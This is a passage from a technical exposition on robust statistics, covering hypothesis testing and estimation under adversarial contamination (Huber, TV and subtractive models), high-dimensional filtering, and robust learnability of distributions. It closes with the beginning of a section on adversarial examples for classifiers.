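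Because the inequality holds at every level, one can generate a draw from P and a draw from p* together so that the draw from P never has the lower value of s. Repeating this independently n times gives two samples, and the sum of log s over the sample from P is never below the sum over the sample from p*. So for any cut-off, the test wrongly picks q at least as often under p* as under P. The same argument with the roles of the two hypotheses swapped shows that q* is the worst choice for the other error.

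The clipped test therefore does no worse against any adversary than against p* and q*. No other test has a lower worst-case error, because the adversary can always choose p* and q*, and the likelihood ratio test is the best one for that pair. This reduces testing between two sets of distributions to testing between two known distributions.

The argument still holds if the adversary contaminates each observation differently, as long as the observations stay independent. *Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination* allows this in its definition, where each observation has its own distribution from the contamination set.

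### Which contamination sets have a least favourable pair

The proof needs one distribution that is the adversary's best choice at every level t, but many sets of distributions don't contain one. Suppose the adversary has two loaded four-sided dice, one that lands only on 2 or 4 and another that lands only on 1 or 3, each with equal chances. It must use the first die to make "2" as likely as possible, with probability 1/2, and the second to make "1, 2 or 3" as likely as possible, with probability 1. Neither die nor any mixture of them does both.

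Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, identified a condition that rules this out. Let v(A) be the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the event A. The condition concerns sets that these ceilings describe completely, meaning that a distribution belongs to the set whenever it stays at or below the ceiling for every event. It requires, for all events A and B,

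v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

A function v with this property, together with some technical ones, is a 2-alternating capacity. For an ordinary probability the two sides are equal. For a contamination set the right side can be larger, because it may count the adversary's budget twice. Under TV contamination with η = 0.1, for example, the adversary can raise the chance of a 1 on a fair die from 0.167 to 0.267, or raise the chance of a 2 by the same amount. But it can only raise the chance of "1 or 2" from 0.333 to 0.433, because the same budget of 0.1 has to cover both. The two loaded dice break the rule when A = "1 or 2" and B = "2 or 3", because the left side is then 1 + 1/2 and the right side is 1/2 + 1/2.

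All three contamination models satisfy the condition. For any event A that is not empty, their ceilings are

- Huber: (1 − η)p(A) + η
- TV: the smaller of p(A) + η and 1
- Subtractive: the smaller of p(A)/(1 − η) and 1

For a model that combines Huber contamination at rate η with a further TV shift of up to δ, Buja gives the largest probability of an event A as the smaller of (1 − η)p(A) + η + δ and 1, where p is the clean distribution. If the distribution can instead move up to a fixed W∞ distance from p, the largest probability of A is the probability under p of landing within that distance of A.

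For sets of this type, Huber and Strassen proved that the minimax tests are ordinary likelihood ratio tests between one fixed pair of distributions. Huber's two solutions from 1965 are special cases of this theorem, which Huber and Strassen said covered all the neighbourhoods in common use. They also found the condition to be "in a certain sense" necessary. Bednarski (1982) showed that if least informative pairs exist, the sets must come from 2-alternating capacities.

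### Two coins

Once the least favourable pair is known, the number of samples needed to tell its two members apart depends on how far apart they are. Total variation is a poor guide to that number. A coin that never lands heads and one that lands heads 1% of the time are 0.01 apart in total variation, and so are coins with chances of 0.50 and 0.51. Telling the first pair apart takes 230 tosses, because a single head rules out the coin that never lands heads, while the second pair takes about 27,000.

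The Hellinger distance h captures the difference. Its square is

h²(p, q) = sum over x of (√p(x) − √q(x))²

For the first pair of coins h² is about 0.01, and for the second it is about 0.0001. This distance is convenient because 1 − h²/2 for n independent observations is the single-observation value raised to the power n. It therefore falls close to zero once n is a few times 1/h², where h² is the value for one observation. The sample complexity is thus of order 1/h²(p, q) without an adversary and 1/h²(p*, q*) with one.

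Let p and q be coins that land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. Their total variation distance is 0.4. Under TV contamination with η = 0.1, the adversary brings the coins as close together as it can by changing their probabilities of heads to 0.4 and 0.6. The upper threshold is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which satisfies the equation in the table: (0.7 − 1.5 × 0.3)/2.5 = 0.1.

The table below gives the hardest pair for each model at η = 0.1. The last column gives the exact number of tosses needed to bring the sum of the two errors to 1/10 or less.

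| Contamination | Hardest pair (chance of heads) | c″ | h² | Tosses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 and 0.7 | none | 0.167 | 17 |
| Subtractive | 0.333 and 0.667 | 2 | 0.114 | 23 |
| Huber | 0.37 and 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.069 | 39 |
| TV | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.040 | 67 |

TV contamination cuts h² from 0.167 to 0.040 and raises the number of tosses about fourfold. In each row, the number of tosses is 2.6 to 2.9 times 1/h².

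In all four rows, the best test picks the coin that matches the majority of the tosses. Clipping shrinks the weight of a head and the weight of a tail equally, so it never changes the decision. The adversary does increase the number of tosses the test needs. If someone unaware of the TV adversary stopped after 17 tosses, the error sum could be 0.40 instead of 0.08.

### When no test works

As η grows, the two thresholds approach 1. If they reach it, p* and q* are the same distribution, and the data carry no information about which hypothesis is true. The equations for c″ give the value of η at which this happens. When c″ = 1, the region H contains the outcomes that are more likely under p than under q, and p(H) − q(H) is the total variation distance between p and q. Substituting this into the three equations gives the limits that Diakonikolas and Kane state: no test works if TV(p, q) is at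 most 2η under TV contamination, η/(1 − η) under Huber contamination or η under subtractive contamination. Vallinayagam and colleagues write the subtractive limit as η/(1 + η) because their η limits how far the adversary can inflate the remaining probabilities, p′ ≤ (1 + η)p, and the share it removes is then η/(1 + η). In the formulas above, η is the removed share.

The two coins are at distance 0.4, so telling them apart becomes impossible at η = 0.2 under TV contamination, 0.286 under Huber contamination and 0.4 under subtraction (2/3 in the other notation). In each case the adversary can make both coins look fair. For example, a subtractive adversary can hide 40% of the first coin's tosses, all of them tails, which leaves equal numbers of heads and tails.

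Below these values a test always exists, but it may need a lot of data. With η = 0.19, a TV adversary can bring the coins to 0.49 and 0.51, which raises the number of tosses needed to about 6,800, and at η = 0.2 no number of tosses is enough.

### Sudden jumps in the number of samples

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that the sample complexity can jump well before the point where telling the two distributions apart becomes impossible, as well as near it. They first bound the size of such a jump by showing that, as long as η is at most a quarter of TV(p, q), the sample complexity under all three models lies between the order of 1/TV(p, q) and the order of 1/TV(p, q)².

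The upper bound comes from Scheffé's test, which counts the observations that fall where p is at least as large as q. The expected share of such observations differs by TV(p, q) between the two clean distributions. An adversary can shift each share by at most η, so at least half of the gap remains, and detecting it takes on the order of 1/TV(p, q)² samples.

Their example of a jump has only three outcomes. For a small number a, let

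p = (1/2 − 10a, 1/2 + 8a, 2a)

q = (1/2, 1/2, 0)

The third outcome is rare under p and never happens under q, so seeing it once proves that the samples came from p. It contributes 2a to h², while the first two outcomes contribute only terms of order a². Without an adversary, a test needs on the order of 1/a samples, about enough to see the third outcome.

A TV adversary with η = a can move half of the third outcome's probability out of p and add the same amount to q, so the outcome has probability a under both and no longer helps tell them apart. Only the slight differences in the first two outcomes remain, and the sample complexity rises to order 1/a². If η is a little smaller, the third outcome is still somewhat more common under p, and this small difference can provide more evidence than the first two outcomes. The table gives 1/h² for the hardest pair, which is the sample complexity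 up to a constant factor.

| TV contamination η | a = 0.001 | a = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 500,000 |
| 0.5a | 2,900 | 3.7 million |
| 0.9a | 13,200 | 99 million |
| a | 15,600 | 15.6 billion |

Raising η from 0.9a to a multiplies the number of samples by nearly 160 when a = 0.000001, but adds only 18% when a = 0.001. The jump is severe in the limit of very small a, but may hardly be visible in problems with contamination of a few per cent. In that limit, for any t between 0 and 1/2, increasing η from a − a^(1+t) to a raises the sample complexity from order 1/a^(1+2t) to order 1/a², although the increase is a vanishing fraction of η.

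The same pair of distributions produces jumps under the other two models, at η close to 2a. A Huber adversary cannot remove the third outcome from p, so it has to add about 2a of it to q. A subtractive adversary has to delete the outcome from p entirely, because it cannot add it to q. If it deletes slightly too little, a few occurrences remain under p, and any one of them proves that the data came from p.

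Vallinayagam and colleagues get similar jumps without the zero in q, when the third outcome has probability 3a under p and a under q. They attribute the jumps to a mismatch between two distance measures. The contamination sets limit how much probability moves, while the sample complexity depends on the Hellinger distance, which is very sensitive to changes in the probabilities of rare outcomes. If the contamination sets were Hellinger balls, there would be no jumps.

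Contamination of at most h²(p, q)/9 changes the sample complexity by at most a constant factor, and so does any sufficiently small increase in η of order η². For subtraction, jumps begin at exactly order η². For the other two models, the example produces jumps only for increases larger than order η^(3/2), and what happens between η² and η^(3/2) is an open question.

The example rules out any general method for turning a test robust to contamination η into one robust to 1.01η with only a constant factor more data. The jumps also make it unlikely that anyone will find a simple formula for the sample complexity in terms of p, q and η.

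### Guessing the corrupted fraction wrongly

The thresholds c′ and c″ depend on η, which a statistician rarely knows exactly. If η is known only to lie between η₁ and η₂, the minimax test is the one for η₂, because the contamination sets grow with η and the set for η₂ contains all the others. This test requires the sample complexity at η₂. If the true value is η₁, the statistician may have collected far more data than necessary, by as much as the jumps in sample complexity described above.

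Guessing too low a contamination level can do more harm. Vallinayagam and colleagues consider the three-outcome example with a test whose thresholds are set for slightly less contamination than the adversary uses. They prove that when a is small enough, one of the two error probabilities approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Under TV contamination, a test designed for η = 0.9a still counts the third outcome as evidence for p, with a ratio of 1.1/0.9. An adversary with a budget of a can make that outcome slightly more common under q than the test allows for. When a is small enough, the extra occurrences outweigh the evidence for q from the first two outcomes, so the sum of the logarithms drifts towards p even though the clean distribution is q. A 10% underestimate of the budget is enough to cause this when a = 0.000001, but not when a = 0.001, where the test still converges on the right answer.

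Subtraction leads to the opposite mistake. If p is true, the third outcome should appear a few times in the sample. An adversary with a slightly larger budget deletes every occurrence, and the test then returns q.

### Comparing the three models

In the three-outcome example with η = a, TV contamination requires of the order of 1/a² samples, while Huber and subtractive contamination require only of the order of 1/a. Judged at the same η, the models can therefore be very far apart. But the other two catch up at about twice the budget, and Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair of distributions. Write n(η) for the sample complexity under each model and ≲ for "at most a constant times". If η is at most TV(p, q)/4, and small enough in the comparisons that involve subtraction, then for any fixed δ > 0

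n_Huber(η) ≲ n_TV(η) ≲ n_Huber(2η)

n_Sub(η) ≲ n_TV(η) ≲ n_Sub((2 + δ)η)

n_Sub(η) ≲ n_Huber(η) ≲ n_Sub((1 + δ)η)

The constants may depend on δ but not on p, q or η. The factor 2 in the first line is the best possible in general, and the small allowance δ in the other two cannot be dropped.

The coin example fits this pattern. Huber contamination requires 39 tosses at η = 0.1, while TV contamination requires 29 at η = 0.05 and 67 at η = 0.1.

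The result is surprising because the contamination sets do not nest in this way. The TV set contains the Huber and subtractive sets for the same η, but multiplying η by a constant does not generally make either of those sets contain the TV set. A TV adversary can completely erase an outcome that has probability η under the clean distribution. A Huber adversary with a budget of 100η < 1 cannot, because some of the clean data remains. A subtractive adversary can erase an outcome but cannot create one that the clean distribution lacks. So one adversary cannot in general imitate another, even with a much larger budget, but it can make p and q about as hard to tell apart.

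The proof for Huber and TV contamination uses the clipping thresholds. At equal thresholds, h² for the two least favourable pairs differs by a factor of at most 2. The thresholds for TV contamination at η/2 are at least as far from 1 as those for Huber contamination at η, and moving thresholds farther from 1 never decreases h². The comparisons also extend to adaptive adversaries, again with a small change in η.

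Some models of contamination are not comparable in this sense. Suppose the adversary can change each outcome's probability only by a factor between 1 − Cη and 1 + Cη. In the three-outcome example, it then cannot create the third outcome under q or remove much of it under p. With η = a, for any constant C and small enough a, a test needs on the order of 1/a samples against this adversary, but on the order of 1/a² against a TV adversary.

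## Robustness as error in learning a distribution or its mean

A laboratory testing which of two rods it has measured knows both possible lengths beforehand. More often, a laboratory knows only that readings scatter around the true length with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and it must estimate the length from the data. The estimate may be of a single parameter, such as the mean, or of an entire distribution. The error is still the estimate's distance from the clean distribution's true parameter or from the clean distribution itself.

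### How two possible truths limit every estimator

The limits on testing also apply to estimation. Suppose the clean distribution could be P₁ or P₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂, and TV(P₁, P₂) is at most 2η. Their average, Z = (P₁ + P₂)/2, is within η of both, so a TV adversary can turn either of them into Z. The statistician then sees draws from Z in both cases and, as with the two coins, any estimate misses one of the means by at least |μ₁ − μ₂|/2. For at least one of the clean distributions, the error is therefore at least this large with probability 1/2 or more, however large the sample.

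For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means a distance D apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(D/2) − 1. Setting this equal to 2η gives

D/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + η)

At η = 0.1 the right side is Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.253. Rods of 10 and 10.5 millimetres can therefore produce identical data, so no estimator can guarantee an error below about 0.25 millimetres. The median achieves this limit because a TV adversary can push it at most to the 60th percentile of the clean distribution. Under Huber contamination, the corresponding limit was 0.14 millimetres.

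The floor rises if the statistician assumes less about the clean data. Suppose the only assumption is a variance of at most 1. A lecture at the University of Washington compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives 1/√η with probability η and 0 otherwise. They are η apart in total variation, but their means differ by √η. A symmetric version uses the adversary's full budget at η = 0.1:

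- P₁ gives −2.5 with probability 0.2, and 0 otherwise.
- P₂ gives +2.5 with probability 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

Both distributions have variance 1, the distance between them is 0.2, and their means are −0.5 and 0.5. The error floor is therefore at least 0.5, twice the Gaussian value. The median is a poor choice for this family even without an adversary, since it is 0 for both distributions and differs from each mean by 0.5.

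### Minimum-distance estimation

In 1988, David Donoho and Richard Liu studied the minimum-distance estimator, a general method meant to work for any family of clean distributions, including those where the median fails. It finds the member of the family closest to the observed distribution and returns that member's mean, or whatever other parameter the statistician wants.

The proof that it works takes two steps. Call the clean distribution P, the observed one P′ and the estimator's choice Q. Since P is in the family and lies within η of P′, the closest member Q must also lie within η of P′. By the triangle inequality, P and Q are at most 2η apart. The error is therefore no larger than the modulus of continuity at 2η:

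m(2η) = sup of |μ₁ − μ₂| over all P₁, P₂ in the family with TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ 2η

The adversary may choose a P′ outside the family, but the modulus only compares distributions inside the family, so the modulus is much easier to calculate. By the two-point argument, no estimator can guarantee an error below m(2η)/2, so the minimum-distance estimator is within a factor of two of the best possible.

For a mean in one dimension, a statistician who knows η can remove even this factor. Any two members of the family within η of P′ are within 2η of each other, so the means of all such members lie in an interval of length m(2η). The statistician can take the centre of the smallest such interval as the estimate, which is then at most m(2η)/2 from the true mean.

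Gross outliers do little harm to this kind of estimator. If 90% of the readings come from a Gaussian centred at 10 with standard deviation 1 and the rest equal 1,000, the closest Gaussian with standard deviation 1 is centred at exactly 10, while the median is 10.14. Attacks do damage when they make the data resemble another member of the family.

The minimum-distance estimator does not use η, but it requires the family, because no estimator of the mean can have bounded error without some restriction on the clean distribution.

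### Resilience and the midpoint argument

Zhu and colleagues bound the modulus using a property called resilience. A distribution is resilient at level s with bound ρ if deleting any share s of its mass and rescaling the rest moves its mean by at most ρ.

If two resilient distributions P₁ and P₂ are at total variation distance s or less, their means μ₁ and μ₂ are at most 2ρ apart. To prove this, we take the smaller of the two densities at each point, which gives a curve with area 1 − TV(P₁, P₂), and rescale it to get a distribution R. Since we can obtain R from either P₁ or P₂ by deleting mass and rescaling, resilience implies that its mean is within ρ of both μ₁ and μ₂. Setting s = 2η gives m(2η) ≤ 2ρ.

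The argument turns a question about an adversary who can add points anywhere into one about deletions, which can do only limited damage. With a variance of at most 1, the limit is easy to compute. Put the mean at 0 and suppose the deleted share s has mean m. The rest must then have mean −sm/(1 − s), and the variance is at least

sm² + (1 − s)(sm/(1 − s))² = sm²/(1 − s)

Since this cannot exceed 1, the mean moves by at most √(s/(1 − s)). At η = 0.1 we have s = 0.2, so the bound is 0.5. The modulus is then at most 1, and the pair of distributions at −2.5 and 2.5 attains this bound. The error floor is half the modulus, or 0.5.

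The same calculation works for a bounded k-th moment, where the average of |X − μ|ᵏ is at most 1. The table lists the lower bounds on the error in estimating a one-dimensional mean from unlimited data under TV contamination.

| Assumption on the clean distribution | Order of the floor | Floor at η = 0.1 | Floor at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | η | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Fourth central moment at most 1 | η^(3/4) | 0.37 | 0.054 |
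| k-th central moment at most 1 | η^(1 − 1/k) | depends on k | depends on k |
| Variance at most 1 | √η | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The assumptions matter most when corruption is rare. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the error floor by a factor of 10 for Gaussian distributions, but only by a factor of 3.5 for distributions with bounded variance.

In several dimensions, the orders stay the same if the assumption holds along every direction. For the last row, this means the covariance matrix must have no eigenvalue above 1. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, also give the floor for sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It is of order η√log(1/η), slightly above the Gaussian floor. The most extreme share η of such a distribution lies about √log(1/η) from the centre. If an adversary deletes that share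 from one side, the remaining data still look like a plausible sub-Gaussian distribution, but with a different mean. A statistician who knows that the clean data are exactly Gaussian can detect the deletion because the tail is missing.

Resilience is also nearly necessary. Suppose deleting a fraction 2η of a clean distribution's mass moves its mean by ρ and leaves another permitted clean distribution. Then, by the two-point argument, no estimator can guarantee an error below ρ/2.

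The minimum-distance estimator cannot use total variation distance on a finite sample. The sample puts all its probability on n points, to which a Gaussian gives probability zero, so the distance between them is always 1. Zhu and colleagues instead use a weaker distance that compares only the share of data beyond a threshold t along a direction v. In d dimensions, sampling changes these shares by an amount of order √(d/n).

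The midpoint argument needs adjusting too. If the tail probabilities of two distributions on a line differ by at most s, we can delete the top fraction s of the first and the bottom fraction s of the second. Each quantile of what is left of the second is then at least as large as the same quantile of what is left of the first, so its mean is at least as large too. Resilience again keeps each original mean within ρ of the mean of what is left, so the first mean exceeds the second by at most 2ρ. In higher dimensions, the same argument applies to the distributions projected onto the line through their means. About d/η² points are then enough to make sampling error comparable to the effect of corruption.

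### Why the coordinatewise median loses a factor √d

Suppose each observation now consists of d measurements, one for each of d rods, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. The estimation error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true lists of lengths. The total variation distance between two such Gaussians depends only on the distance between their means, so the lower bound on the estimation error is still of order η for every d.

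The obvious estimator takes the median of each measurement separately. A Huber adversary with η = 0.1 can add points that are huge in every coordinate, so that each point shifts all d medians at once. Together, these points move each median by 0.14, which gives a Euclidean error of 0.14√d, or 1.4 for 100 rods and 14 for 10,000. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order η√d.

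Tukey proposed a better generalisation. Projecting the data onto any direction v gives a one-dimensional sample whose median lies within order η of the projected mean. A point whose projection matches this median in every direction therefore lies within order η of the true mean. The Tukey median is based on this idea. It is a point as deep as possible in the data, so that every half-space containing it also contains a large share of the observations.

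The breakdown point ranks these estimators in the wrong order. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives a breakdown point of 1/2 for the coordinatewise median and 1/3 for the Tukey median on Gaussian data with added outliers, although the Tukey median has a much smaller error in high dimensions.

Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and the known way to guarantee an error of order η is to check a list of directions whose length grows exponentially with d. Huber remarked that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer". For decades, every known method for high-dimensional data had an error that grew with the dimension, took exponential time or came with no guarantee.

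### Filtering

In 2016, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues) gave the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension d. The same year, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently reached an error that grows only with √log d.

Removing points far from the centre is not enough to protect the mean, because in high dimensions the clean points are far from the centre too. With d = 10,000, the squared distance is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1, so nearly every clean point is about 100 from the centre. An adversary can place 10% of the data at distance 100 in a single direction v. These points are about as far out as the clean ones, but together they move the mean by 10.

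The corrupted points do stand out in the variance along v, which is 1 for clean data and about 901 with the cluster. More generally, corrupted points that move the mean by D must lie about D/η away on average along that direction, which adds about D²/η to the variance there. If the adversary instead scatters the points in random directions, the variance looks normal in every direction, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. An algorithm therefore only has to find corrupted points that shift the mean in the same direction.

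For clean data with variance 1 in every direction, filtering works as follows:

1. Discard points that are implausibly far from a crude centre, such as the coordinatewise median.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction v in which the variance is largest, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
4. If this variance is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
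5. Otherwise, project all the points onto v and find a distance beyond which there are more points than clean data could account for. Remove those points or reduce their weight, and return to step 2.

In the example, step 3 finds a direction close to v. The clean points lie within a few units of 0 along this direction and the corrupted ones lie near 100, so one round removes the corrupted points. A subtler adversary places its points closer to 0, where they overlap with the tail of the clean points. Step 5 then removes some clean points as well, but the proof only requires it to remove more corrupted points than clean ones. Each round therefore brings the remaining data closer to the uncorrupted part of the sample.

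Step 4 relies on the fact that if no direction has unusually large variance, the sample mean is close to the true mean. Suppose η = 0.1 and the largest variance in any direction is 1.5 in a very large sample. Split the data into the surviving clean points (90%) and the corrupted points (10%), and let g be the distance between the two groups' means. Along the line joining the means, the total variance is at least 0.9 times the clean group's variance plus 0.09g². The adversary may have deleted the most extreme tenth of the clean points, but this cannot reduce the clean group's variance below 0.62. So 0.09g² is at most 1.5 − 0.56 = 0.94, and g is at most 3.2. The corrupted points therefore shift the mean by at most 0.32, and the deletions shift the clean group's mean by at most another 0.20. The total error is at most 0.52 in any number of dimensions.

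Diakonikolas and Kane state the general version for a *stable* sample. A sample is stable if removing any η-fraction of its points moves the mean by at most δ in every direction and leaves the variance within δ²/η of 1. If the largest variance of the corrupted sample is 1 + λ, its mean is off by at most the order of δ + √(ηλ). A clean Gaussian sample of order d/η² points is stable with δ of order η√log(1/η), and the method's error is of the same order. For bounded covariance, the error is of order √η.

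A slower alternative assigns weights to the data points instead of removing any. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − η)n), so the total weight cannot concentrate on a few points, and the weighted covariance must have no large eigenvalue. Equal weights on the surviving clean points meet both conditions, so a solution exists, and convex programming can find one in polynomial time.

The follow-up *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) uses a filter of the same design for sub-Gaussian data. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, it also extended the approach to much weaker assumptions on the clean data and showed that the filter works on real and synthetic data sets.

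### The gap between possible and efficient

For sub-Gaussian distributions and distributions with bounded covariance, the efficient algorithms match the error floor up to a constant factor. For exactly Gaussian data, the floor is of order η, but filtering achieves only η√log(1/η). The extra factor of √log(1/η) is small at realistic levels of corruption (about 1.5 at η = 0.1 and 3 at η = 0.0001, ignoring constants), but it grows without limit as η shrinks.

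The evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap comes from the statistical query model. An algorithm in this model has no access to individual data points, but it can query the average of any function of the data and get an answer that is accurate up to some tolerance. Filtering fits this model because it needs only means, variances and tail shares. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves lower bounds for such algorithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues take these bounds as evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on the error they achieve by more than a constant factor.

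*Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) conjectures the corresponding claim for all polynomial-time algorithms. Some caution is in order because some efficient algorithms fall outside the statistical query model. The standard example is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of parity equations that no efficient statistical query algorithm can solve.

The gap also depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) reports an efficient algorithm whose error is optimal up to constants. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) cite this line of work as strong evidence that efficient algorithms can do better when the adversary only adds points. This is plausibly because added points that shift the mean also raise the variance. An adversary who can also delete points may remove clean ones from the tails and bring the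 variance back to normal.

### Learning a whole distribution

Sometimes the mean is not enough. To know how often a reading will exceed 12 millimetres, the laboratory needs the whole distribution, and the natural measure of error is the total variation distance between its answer and the clean distribution. A class of distributions is *robustly learnable* if there is a constant C and a procedure such that, for every clean distribution in the class and every η,

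TV(answer, clean distribution) ≤ C·η + γ

with high probability. The term γ can be as small as one likes, provided the sample is large enough, and the required sample size must not depend on which member of the class is the clean distribution. Ordinary learnability is the same condition with η = 0.

Ben-David and colleagues instead compare the answer with the observed distribution. The choice matters little with this loss, because the observed and clean distributions are at most η apart, so switching from one to the other changes C by at most 1. For a mean, the same switch can change the error by an unlimited amount.

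In 1985, Yannis Yatracos published a procedure that achieves a small C for any finite list of candidates f₁, …, f_M. For each pair, let Aᵢⱼ be the set of outcomes more likely under fᵢ than under fⱼ. The procedure compares the share of the data in each set with the probability that each candidate gives to that set. It then picks the candidate whose largest mismatch over all the sets is smallest. With two candidates, only one set needs to be checked, and the procedure is a version of Scheffé's test.

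To find the constant, suppose the clean distribution is fᵢ and the procedure picks fⱼ. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all the sets, between the share of the data and the observed distribution's probability. The mismatch of fᵢ is then at most η + Δ on every set. That of fⱼ is no larger, or the procedure would not have picked it. On Aᵢⱼ, the probabilities under fᵢ and fⱼ therefore differ by at most 2η + 2Δ. But the difference on this particular set is the total variation distance between the two, so

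TV(fⱼ, fᵢ) ≤ 2η + 2Δ

The constant is 2 when measured against the clean distribution and 3, the figure usually quoted, when measured against the observed distribution. The two-point argument shows that no procedure can have a constant below 1 for any class with pairs of members at distance 2η.

The sampling term Δ grows very slowly with the number of candidates. With 10,000 data points and 1,000 candidates, it stays below 0.03 with 95% probability, so at η = 0.1 the error is at most 0.26. With a million candidates, the bound rises to 0.28. For an infinite class, one can use a finite list in which every member of the class has a neighbour within γ. This adds at most 3γ to the error.

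Long lists make the procedure slow, and the efficient alternatives have weaker guarantees. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues achieve a total variation error of order η(log(1/η))^(3/2) in polynomial time, using roughly d²/η² points. For a mixture of a fixed number of spherical Gaussians, their error is of order √η, up to logarithmic factors.

### Which classes stay learnable

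If a learner that predicts labels can learn a class from clean data, it can also learn that class when no member fits the data exactly. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether the same holds for learning distributions, with an oblivious adversary and no limit on computing time. They found that it does if the adversary can only add to the clean distribution, but not if the adversary can delete from it.

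The positive result uses the clean points that remain in the sample. The robust learner splits the data in two and runs the ordinary learner on every subset of a suitable size from the first part. At least one subset contains only clean points and yields a good candidate. Because that subset is unknown, the robust learner then uses Yatracos's procedure on the second part to choose among the candidates. This is too slow to be practical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to leave out ten points from a hundred. But the number of candidates is finite, and the sampling term grows only with the square root of its logarithm, so a finite sample is enough.

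This method fails when the adversary deletes points, because no subset of the remaining points contains the deleted ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that no other method works either. They begin with a class of distributions that cannot be learned from any finite sample, and add to each distribution a point that identifies it.

One version of the idea starts with a distribution that is uniform over a hidden half of the numbers from 1 to 2N. If N is far larger than the sample size, the learner sees almost none of the hidden half, and its best guess has a total variation error of about 1/2. Each distribution in the new class gives a total probability of b to such a hidden half, b² to a code number that identifies the distribution, and the rest to a fixed outcome that carries no information.

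This class is learnable for every b and N. To reach an error of about γ, the learner draws somewhat more than 1/γ² points. If the code appears among them, it identifies the distribution exactly. Otherwise, b is probably no larger than γ, and the learner can ignore the hidden half. An adversary with η = b² can delete the code, which leaves an error of about b/2.

| Probability of the hidden half, b | Corrupted fraction η = b² | Unavoidable error, about b/2 | Error divided by η |
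|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 500 |

The last column grows without limit, so no constant C can satisfy the definition of robust learnability.

Deletion was the mildest kind of contamination for estimating a mean, but it is the harmful kind here because the learner depends on a rare outcome that the adversary can erase. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that any class that remains learnable under deletion is robustly learnable under TV contamination. The learner again tries every subset of a suitable size to remove the additions, and by assumption it can handle the deletions.

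A private learner cannot depend on a few telltale points in this way. Under pure differential privacy with parameter κ, changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^κ, so changing ηn records changes that probability by at most a factor of e^(κηn). If the learner fails on clean data with probability β, it fails on corrupted data with probability at most βe^(κηn), which is below 1 when η < log(1/β)/(κn). For example, with κ = 1 and β = 0.00005, an adversary who changes five records raises the failure probability to at most about 0.7%. *Privacy Induces Robustness* uses this bound to turn limits on robust algorithms into limits on private ones.

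Ben-David and colleagues prove that every class learnable under pure differential privacy is also robustly learnable, even against deletions. Approximate differential privacy, which allows the limit on outputs to fail with small probability, does not guarantee this. A version of the class with codes is learnable under approximate differential privacy but is not robustly learnable against deletions.

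Some classes of distributions have a *sample compression scheme*, which means that a few well-chosen data points and a few extra bits are enough to reconstruct the distribution approximately. For a Gaussian on the line, two points suffice, one near μ − σ and one near μ + σ. Their midpoint gives the mean, and half their distance gives the standard deviation. To find suitable points, a learner can try all the possibilities and select among the resulting candidates, as in the method for additions.

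Boushehrian and Najafi (2025), in *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that such classes remain learnable when an adversary alters at most s of the n points and moves each coordinate by at most B. If the scheme uses k points and t bits, and clean data would require n₀ points to reach a total variation error of γ, then it is enough to have

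n ≥ n₀ + (ks + ts + ds²)/γ² · log(1 + B)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. As an application, they obtain sample bounds for learning mixtures of Gaussians from corrupted data.

The guarantee allows an arbitrarily small error γ, which would be impossible under the error floor if the adversary controlled a fixed fraction of the data. But the term ds² limits s to at most about γ√(n/d). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million points in one dimension and γ = 0.1, the adversary may alter about 100 points, or 0.01%. This fraction shrinks as the sample grows.

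This limit on the budget also explains why the theorem does not contradict Ben-David and colleagues, who show that a compression scheme for clean data does not guarantee one for corrupted data. In the class with codes, compression is as easy as it can be, because the code number alone identifies the distribution. An adversary who deletes a fixed share of the probability can remove every copy of the code from a sample of any size, but one who can alter only s points cannot do so once the sample contains more than s copies.

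## Robustness as correct classification within an epsilon-ball

The error floors in learning and testing come from an adversary who corrupts the data a procedure learns from. An adversary can also attack a neural network after training, because other people choose the inputs it classifies. For example, someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter usually can't change the filter's training data, but they can edit the picture.

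In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images that looked identical to people but that neural networks classified differently. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues observed the phenomenon independently, and that researchers had studied similar attacks on spam filters much earlier.

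Contamination models do not suit this problem because they let an adversary replace an input with anything. If the adversary swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer. The attack is only interesting if the right answer stays the same, and the usual way to ensure this is to limit how far the adversary can move the input.

### Adversarial risk

Let x be an input, y its correct label, h the classifier and L a loss. The adversarial risk at radius ε is

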